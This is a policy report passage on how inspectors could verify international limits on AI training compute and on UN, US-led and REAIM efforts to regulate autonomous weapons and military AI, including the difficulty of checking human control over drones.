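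Electricity records can help inspectors identify AI data centres because AI chips draw a steady load day and night. But between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, and cryptocurrency mines and smelters also run around the clock. Sharing the records can also expose industrial secrets. Inspectors would need power companies to cooperate, which a cheating government could prevent, and a site with its own generators wouldn't appear in the records.

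These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately conceal a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. At that size, the state could finish the forbidden run in a month. It might also spread the work over many small sites.

Some writers have suggested that a state could hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it unclear whether anyone could do this at the scale leading models require, and examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a site. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience of building underwater, so a state that hired one would increase the number of people who could expose the project.

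### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, compare them with the registry and look for signs of tampering. They can also check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. Cameras can monitor the site between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

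Inspectors do not have to examine everything. Suppose 1 percent of a country's declared servers are breaking the rules and inspectors choose 300 at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This holds whether the country has declared 100,000 servers or a million. Detection is much harder when violations are rarer. If only 0.1 percent of servers break the rules, inspectors checking the same number find a violation just 26 percent of the time, and they need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95 percent. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they examine, they find one 78 percent of the time with a sample of 300 in the original case.

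A sample of any size covers only servers on the list, so a state that moved its forbidden project to a hidden building before declaring its servers would pass every check.

Inspectors learn about a site's layout and equipment when they visit, though the host can limit this by escorting them. A worse problem is that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present without learning how they were used before the visit. A developer with 100,000 chips could start and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations between two quarterly visits, so inspectors need evidence that remains after the run ends.

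### Re-running part of the training

Shavit's scheme from 2023 was meant to provide such evidence:

1. AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model, including the data, the code and intermediate versions.
3. Inspectors retrieve snapshots from randomly chosen chips and ask for the training record that explains them.
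4. They re-run parts of that record and check that the results match.

Repeating a few randomly chosen parts of a training run takes far less computation than repeating all of it, and a developer that doesn't know which parts inspectors will choose has to keep an honest record of every part. If the results match the record, inspectors have good evidence that the declared training took place. But they cannot tell from this alone whether the same data centre also ran other computations.

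A dishonest developer might forge a record that passes the test. Baker and colleagues describe further tests to catch such forgeries, but researchers have not fully solved the problem. Inspectors also have to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

The record contains a company's model, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing it in a "trusted cluster", a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, so it knows that the tests are genuine. The side under inspection controls the surrounding room, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so it knows that little more than the verdict gets out. Nobody has yet built a cluster like this for two rival governments.

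### Sensors on power and networks

Inspectors could look for undeclared work at a declared site by measuring how heavily its chips are being used. If a company says its chips spent March on one training run, their power use should match that run. A chip that draws more power than the declared work requires, or seems unusually slow at it, may be doing other work.

Such measurements are imprecise. If they cannot detect hidden use below 5 percent of a site's capacity, a developer at a site with 10,000 chips could secretly use 500 of them and complete about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is well below a limit of 10²⁶ but several times a limit of 10²⁴. At a site with 100,000 chips, the developer could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations by spreading it over about 19 months.

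Network taps, which copy some of the data that chips exchange, could show in more detail what the chips are doing. But they would handle more sensitive information, and a tap with a hidden function could be used to spy on the site or sabotage it, so both sides would have to examine the design and take sample devices apart. A developer could defeat a tap by encrypting the data, unless the developer had to share the key. Taps that monitor all traffic between chips would also require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced equipment.

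*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that would record everything passing between a group of chips and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from the recording whether the chips had been used within the rules. The proposal does not address undeclared facilities.

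Simple power sensors could go into existing data centres, whereas the full system needs further research and perhaps millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

Chips could also produce evidence of how they were used. Many already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software. A stronger version could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing its contents. A pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and OpenMined suggests that private testing can work between parties willing to cooperate.

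A chip could also block forbidden work, or slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. Chips in a hidden data centre would then soon become useless if their owner could not remove the lock.

Current chips are probably not secure enough to verify limits on AI. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security device made by Intel. According to Intel, researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in finished chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

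Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a separate "guarantee processor" that would monitor an AI chip from inside the same tamper-resistant enclosure. The United States and China would each worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. They could design the processor together and justify every choice, or each could supply its own and have the device lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think the project could still be viable even if this duplication raised the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent.

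Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every thousand finished devices. Inspectors would then have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and about a 95 percent chance of detecting a batch of 3,000. But one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and the chance of finding it is only 0.1 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing large forbidden training runs than at preventing model theft.

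Locks on chips are also dangerous between rivals, because a government able to switch off another country's chips could sabotage its AI projects without using force. A state that fears this would have good reason to refuse the locks. One remedy is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Another is to let each state license its own chips while the other side watches but cannot interfere, which makes the agreement less threatening but harder to enforce.

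### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Governments can learn about violations from people without waiting for new hardware. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Witnesses could reveal any kind of violation they know about, including a hidden data centre or a faked training record.

Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see parts of their employer's declarations in private and meet inspectors regularly. If everyone attends the meetings, a government cannot easily tell who has reported something. Inspectors could offer rewards, and they could limit their questions to the agreement so that employees do not reveal unrelated secrets.

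A state could try to prevent leaks by using a small, loyal team and keeping it under surveillance. Even a large workforce does not guarantee an early leak. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed many people for years before Pasechnik defected. AI may also reduce the number of witnesses as it takes over more of the research, though people would probably still build and maintain the data centres.

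Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission, but may be unable to show what they found without exposing a source. Other methods will produce ambiguous results, such as an unexplained power reading, which a fearful state might treat as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages: first asking for clarification, then investigating more closely, then temporarily shutting down the chips concerned, and finally imposing limited penalties.

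### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

All limits on computing power weaken as AI becomes more efficient. Better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations, and faster chips perform those operations in less space. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and that this number halves every year. After four years it takes about 6 × 10²⁴. Finishing the training in 289 days requires 10,000 chips today. In four years it would require 625 of the same chips, or about 156 if chips have become four times as fast. If the new chips use no more power than the old ones, the project fits into two containers.

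If the limit stayed at 10²⁶, the developer would not need to hide. To cover the same capability, the parties would have to lower the limit to a sixteenth of its original value, which would subject many more companies and universities to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first method to fail as limits fall, because the other methods deal with chips that inspectors already know about.

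Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can block a particular capability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced projects, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spread. They define a large project relative to the best chips available at the time, so the computing threshold rises as chips improve. This keeps the limit relatively easy to verify but leaves older capabilities unregulated. That is a particular weakness for military AI, because a weapon may need only a model that was advanced several years earlier.

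The parties could put the limit in a technical annex and review it every six months, using evidence of how many operations new models need to reach agreed test scores. Aarne and Petrie also recommend monitoring and renegotiating technical thresholds. For rules enforced by the chips themselves, they consider time-limited updates, with a basic set of rules to fall back on.

The default outcome when the parties disagree may matter more than how often they meet. A government that benefits from the old limit can delay a new one, so the agreement could lower the limit automatically each year unless both sides decided otherwise. They could also slow the limit's erosion by restricting chip production or expensive experiments on new algorithms. Baker and colleagues call this a costly option, and much of the cost would fall on civilian users of AI.

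## International talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments have tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons in talks under a UN weapons convention, through a declaration drafted by the United States, and at a series of summits. They have mostly not settled how anyone would check compliance, since counting chips cannot show whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire.

### The weapons convention

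The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, because it selects and attacks targets by itself. A drone whose operator picks every target remotely is not autonomous, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

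Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be legally binding. They adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week at a meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text defines the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them and requires human judgement and control. It also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to hold people accountable.

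The experts argued about the definition of autonomous weapons until the end. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person has set the target's parameters. Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a weapon's purpose or main function. The group rejected this, and the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to a UN transcript of the closing session. The definition covers a weapon that chooses its own target from a class, such as any tank it finds, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation that its users have identified.

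The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had assessed the July draft. That draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and it omitted an earlier rule that allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted that rule restored because the status of other targets can change. For example, a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon detects it.

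The text became weaker still in September. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise human control.

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, which lets any member block a decision. On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that procedural disputes prevented the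 conference from reviewing how well members apply the existing convention.

Russia, the United States and China all accept the convention as the place for these talks but want different outcomes. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for more expert work, and in October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it would support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, a position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes as deliberately ambiguous.

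These positions say little about states' motives. *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) observes that states are usually reluctant to limit an advanced military technology once they have acquired it. This applies whether they want the technology for protection or for conquest.

### Votes at the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly no state has a veto, but resolutions like these do not bind anyone.

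| Resolution | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |
| Military AI in general | General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Support has hardly changed since the Assembly's 2024 resolution, which 166 states backed, but later resolutions have called for more. The 2025 resolution urged the convention's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). The 2026 resolution called directly for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea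 and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

In the nuclear resolution, which Mexico proposed, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents. These votes do not show that the six intend to automate a nuclear launch. The United States, for example, had agreed with China a year earlier that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. The resolution went further by also covering the systems that warn leaders and carry their orders.

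### The Political Declaration and the summits

In 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing governments promise to take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their military AI systems are lawful, and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also promise to train operators not to trust the software too readily, to test systems throughout their service, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version, from February, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the final text in November.

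By late 2024 nearly 60 states, many of them American allies, had endorsed the Political Declaration, but China and Russia had not. Probably neither wanted to endorse standards that the United States, its main rival, had written largely in line with existing Pentagon policy. Russia dislikes new prohibitions, but that doesn't explain its absence, because the Declaration contains none. Endorsing states agree to publish appropriate information about how they carry out their promises, but each decides what is appropriate.

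The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to bring more countries into the discussion. More than 60 states endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that China did not endorse it mainly because the text called for human involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Xi accepted a similar principle in his statement with Biden two months later, so China may have objected more to the wording or the forum than to the idea.

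The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support. Of the 85 countries present, 35 initially signed its declaration, according to Waldersee (2026) in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Waldersee also reported that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign anything jointly. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing states, which do not include the United States, China or Russia. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

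| | Convention talks | Political Declaration | REAIM summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Lethal autonomous weapons | All military AI | All military AI |
| **Support** | Consensus on the experts' text, none on making it binding | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | 45 states for the 2026 text |
| **Major powers outside** | None | China, Russia | United States, China, Russia |
| **Who checks compliance** | Each state checks itself | Each state checks itself | Each state checks itself |

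### One drone, two kinds of software

A drone that needs its operator's approval for each strike can have the same airframe, camera and warhead as one that attacks anything its software recognises as a tank. A software update could turn either into the other overnight.

A rival could not tell from photographs or a count of the drones whether they were autonomous or controlled by a person. Watching them in combat would help only slightly. A radio link suggests that someone is connected to the drone, but that person may not be making any decisions. A drone without a link may be flying to a target its operator chose before launch. Even after an attack, according to Anews, public information does not always establish how much people were involved.

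An inspector who could read the drone's software would learn more, but the owner could load a different version after the inspector left. Reading the software would also reveal which targets the drone recognises and perhaps how to fool it. This is a severe form of the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

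The experts' definition removes part of the difficulty, because an investigator who recovers a drone from a battlefield has to prove only that it could have acted alone, not that it did so in a given attack. But most of the experts' rules concern how states use such weapons, so the missing evidence about human control still matters. An update could also give the next drone an ability that the captured one lacked. France told the September meeting that the text still lacked provisions on legal reviews of modified systems and on limiting how far a weapon can change its own mission parameters. The United States wanted more time to work out when states should review modifications.

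### Limits, reviews, logs and visible bans

Governments could restrict what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long. For example, a state could declare that its drones will attack only warships, inside a marked area of sea, for no more than two hours after launch. Other states could notice a strike outside the area or on a fishing boat. A small battery or fuel tank would limit a drone's range and endurance regardless of its software. But outsiders would see a breach of the target rule only after the attack, and a single strike on the wrong target might result from a malfunction.

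In a legal review, a government's lawyers examine a new weapon before the armed forces use it and can require changes or reject it. Reviews may help rivals too by preventing accidents. However, each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and Türkiye insisted that each do so according to its own legal obligations. A later update may also make the findings out of date, unless the state agrees to review significant changes.

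Mission logs could show what happened in a disputed attack. A useful log would record the software version, what the sensors detected, what the operator saw and when the operator approved the strike. If one person approved 40 strikes in a minute, the approval was probably a formality. A state could give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the mission, and the state would release the log only if an incident led to an inquiry. The fingerprint would not expose a log that was false from the start, and a state could refuse to release a log that incriminated it.

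The remaining option is to ban things that other states can observe. Horowitz and Scharre propose keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles, for example, and states could also keep all uncrewed weapons out of a border zone. Neither ban would require anyone to decide how autonomous each vehicle is, and satellites, patrols and captured equipment would provide some evidence of compliance. But both bans would also exclude drones under full human control and leave autonomous weapons unrestricted elsewhere. A ban on targeting people, which the ICRC considers essential, would be harder to verify. A large anti-ship missile is clearly unsuited to hunting individuals, but a small drone might attack either a soldier or a parked radar, depending on its software.

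### Whether rules without checks can reassure

Sceptics argue that a rule nobody can check restrains only states that would have complied anyway. They can point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after Moscow had signed the treaty against such weapons. Fear can also lead states to abandon limits they have accepted. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they felt threatened by Russia. Similarly, a frightened state that suspects its rival of letting drones attack without human approval will be tempted to do the same, even if both have signed an agreement against it.

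The United States and Russia have spent years resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, which suggests that signing one may constrain a government at least somewhat. Otherwise, an ambitious government would sign every text and ignore it. The two states presumably expect a treaty to constrain them through their own lawyers and officers, or through criticism from allies.

Rules can also reassure states by setting out what each side should expect after an accident. For example, a drone might fire on a patrol boat whose government puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. Both countries have agreed that after such an incident the drone's owner will ground all drones of that type and release the log within a day. If owners do this 80 percent of the time after a malfunction and 20 percent of the time after an attack they ordered, the government's estimate drops to about 10 percent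 when the owner complies and rises to about 63 percent when it doesn't. Without the rule, the owner's silence would mean much less, because nobody would have expected a response.

The boat's government can see whether the drones stop flying and whether the log arrives, so it has learned something without inspecting any software. An attacker could plan to ground its drones afterwards to disguise the attack, and if attackers did so as often as honest owners, the estimate would stay at 0.3. An attacker gives up more by doing this when the drones are part of a larger assault, because grounding them would interrupt it.

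This argument supports rules about visible conduct much more than promises about what a weapon's software does. States that endorse the Political Declaration promise to be able to switch off a misbehaving system, which is a useful start, but a rival cannot see that ability until someone uses it. In September, the American delegation suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, as a confidence-building measure. Such exchanges would reassure rivals more if governments also demonstrated a shutdown to foreign observers, who could confirm that it worked on the drone shown, with the software installed that day.
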